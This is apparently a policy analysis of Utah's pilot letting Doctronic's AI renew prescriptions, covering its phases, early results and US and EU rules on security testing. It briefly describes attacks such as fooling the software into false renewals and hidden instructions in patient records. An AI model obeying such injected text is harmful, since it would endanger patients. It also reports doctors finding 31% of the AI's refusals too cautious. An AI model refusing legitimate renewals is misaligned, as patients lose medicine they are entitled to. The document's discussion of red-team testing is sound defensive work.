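Utah's pilot with Doctronic shows how a staged release can work with real patients. The software renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Patients prove their identity, photograph an old label or pill bottle, and answer questions about their health. The software checks a national prescription database, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

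| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and either side can end the agreement at any time. The agreement ran for 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more.

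The phases relax human approval as well as the limit on patients. The software is a decision-support system in phase one, when a doctor decides, but by phase three it makes most decisions itself. An attacker who fooled the software in phase one would also have to fool a doctor, whereas in phase three the chance of a doctor reviewing a given renewal would be at most one in ten.

Phase one's main strength is that it can expose the software's mistakes before they reach a patient, but 250 patients is a small sample. Even if none of them received a dangerous recommendation from the software, the true rate could still be 1.2%, or 240 among 20,000 patients. After 1,250 cases without a dangerous recommendation, the number could still be 48 among 20,000. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reports that Doctronic expected the system could serve tens of thousands of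 Utah patients in its first year.

The evidence before launch was weaker because it concerned a task other than renewing prescriptions. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99% of cases, which impressed the state's commerce department, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, who thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals first.

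#### The first results

The service began in December 2025. About three months later, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's updates page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, also says that officials had no robust evidence of benefits and needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

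That caution was justified because doctors had approved every renewal, so the clean record reflects their checks as well as the software's performance. The record also depended on someone recognising and reporting incidents. The state did have some evidence about the software alone, because Doctronic analysed the cases in which a doctor had disagreed with the software. The company rated the risk in these cases as none, minor, or minor to moderate.

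In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its chair, Alan Smith, later pointed out that the list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The state refused the request, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that the company would have to show that the system was safe before each new phase. This is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about phase three. The agreement sets no pass marks for the measures it lists for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI.

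Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported the renewal 97% of the time. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had approved. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of the refusals they reviewed too cautious.

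These doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state had begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and gives no number of patients. After seven months the pilot was still in phase one, which the agreement limits to 250 patients. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the limits as 250 and then 1,000 patients, as the agreement does. But Doctronic told Nolan that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so on that reading phase one could cover 2,250 renewals. Without a published total, outsiders can't tell how much evidence of safety a clean record provides.

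#### Changes during the pilot

Utah has already removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, from the list after safety concerns. The rest of the service continued.

Other changes could be reasons to test security again. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but a less cautious system may also be easier to manipulate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved requirements for records among the changes to the pilot. Records could reveal a new ulcer that a patient forgot to mention, but they could also contain hidden instructions for the AI.

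The agreement doesn't explicitly require a new attack test after such changes, or a penetration test at all. Its cybersecurity clause lists four protections: separate test systems, enough server capacity, management of equipment, and checks that nobody has altered the software. The state received an outside red team's report of potential vulnerabilities and concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That conclusion doesn't cover attackers, so phase three needs a test in which someone tries to get a false renewal past the software without a doctor's help.

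Utah's programme has also grown by adding companies. By October 2026 it included Legion, Nolla and August AI as well as Doctronic, and two health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. If each began with 250 patients, they would have 10,000 in total, even with every pilot still in its first phase. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended.

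The Next Web argues that the FDA should judge safety, rather than a commerce department charged with encouraging AI. Utah's willingness to remove drugs and order an outside review counts in the state's favour. But the objection is strongest on security, where a regulator has to look for attacks that neither the company nor its patients will report.

### What US and EU rules require

US law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity recommends that they also submit a penetration test report when they apply to sell a device. The report should describe the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. These details would help a reviewer tell whether the testers spent two weeks attacking the whole system or an afternoon scanning its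 login page. The guidance also recommends testing at regular intervals after release, for example once a year. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the FDA in some other way.

Some decision-support software falls outside these rules. US law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The prescribing adviser might qualify, and its maker then wouldn't have to submit an application with a penetration test. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told reporters in July that it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots.

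The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs. Where appropriate, makers must have measures against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A maker would struggle to show that a system resists attacks without simulating them, although the article doesn't prescribe a penetration test.

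The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU medical device law already requires makers to consider information security.

The Act also requires a maker to repeat its formal assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new model could qualify, but a rise from 200 to 50,000 clinicians using the system would not by itself.

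A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which many advisers run on. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The duties concern the model itself, so they don't replace a test of the hospital's letters, logins and clinicians.

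### User numbers as a legal trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of registered end users and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

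The EU's Digital Services Act relies more heavily on user numbers. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU can be designated as very large. Owners of designated services must assess certain risks every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

User thresholds are practical because companies already count their users, an outside auditor can check the count, and small firms avoid rules they can't afford to follow. User numbers also reflect a system's reach, which matters for rare failures, mass phishing and false guidelines that affect everyone at once.

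But the result depends on what the law counts. The hospital group might be one registered business user of a model, although its 50,000 clinicians treat millions of patients. Counting user-days instead of registered accounts would measure exposure better, but would require more detailed records.

A user threshold also triggers testing too late. If the duty to test begins at 10,000 users, the first 9,999 can use an untested system. The owner should have to forecast user growth and test the system before it reaches the threshold.

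The most serious gap in rules based on user numbers is that they miss small systems whose errors can do grave harm. A system that helps twenty officers choose a convoy's route will never reach a threshold designed for consumer services, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. A program that sets doses for 30 intensive-care patients would also be too small, though the Act's high-risk rules could cover it as a medical device. User numbers work better as one of several triggers for testing. A law could require an attack test for any system that can cause death or serious injury, however few people use it, and use the number of users to decide how often the owner must repeat the test.

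### Testing before release and after it

A fixed pre-release test finds flaws before they hurt anyone. It gives a buyer or regulator a result to inspect while they can still refuse the product. Testers can also run the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, on two suppliers' systems, which makes the results easier to compare.

Fixed tests become less useful as suppliers learn to pass them and attackers learn to avoid the methods that suppliers practised against. The product also changes, so an annual penetration test would leave 11 of 12 monthly model updates untested until the following year.

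Testing that continues after release can track changes as they happen, and it can check how well alarms work and how staff respond on the live system. Bug bounties bring in people with different skills, though a fall in reports may only mean that they have stopped looking. During live testing, a letter planted as a test could end up in a real patient's record by mistake, and too many false alarms could teach staff to ignore real ones.

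Testing also costs less per clinician as the number of users grows. Two testers working on the adviser all year for a total of $300,000 would cost $1,500 per clinician in the pilot and $6 in general release. A $500,000 security budget could cover the two testers and two full tests at $93,000 each, with $14,000 left for everything else. For the pilot, one thorough test before launch and automatic reruns of saved attacks would be more realistic.

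The risk of irreversible harm is the strongest reason to require testing before release, because further testing after release cannot help the first patient who receives a fatal dose.

Continued testing can also become an excuse for a careless launch, because a supplier that has already been paid has less reason to make repairs. The hospital could tie part of each stage's payment to the retest, so that the supplier earns nothing extra from 50,000 clinicians until the adviser withstands the attacks it failed at 10,000.
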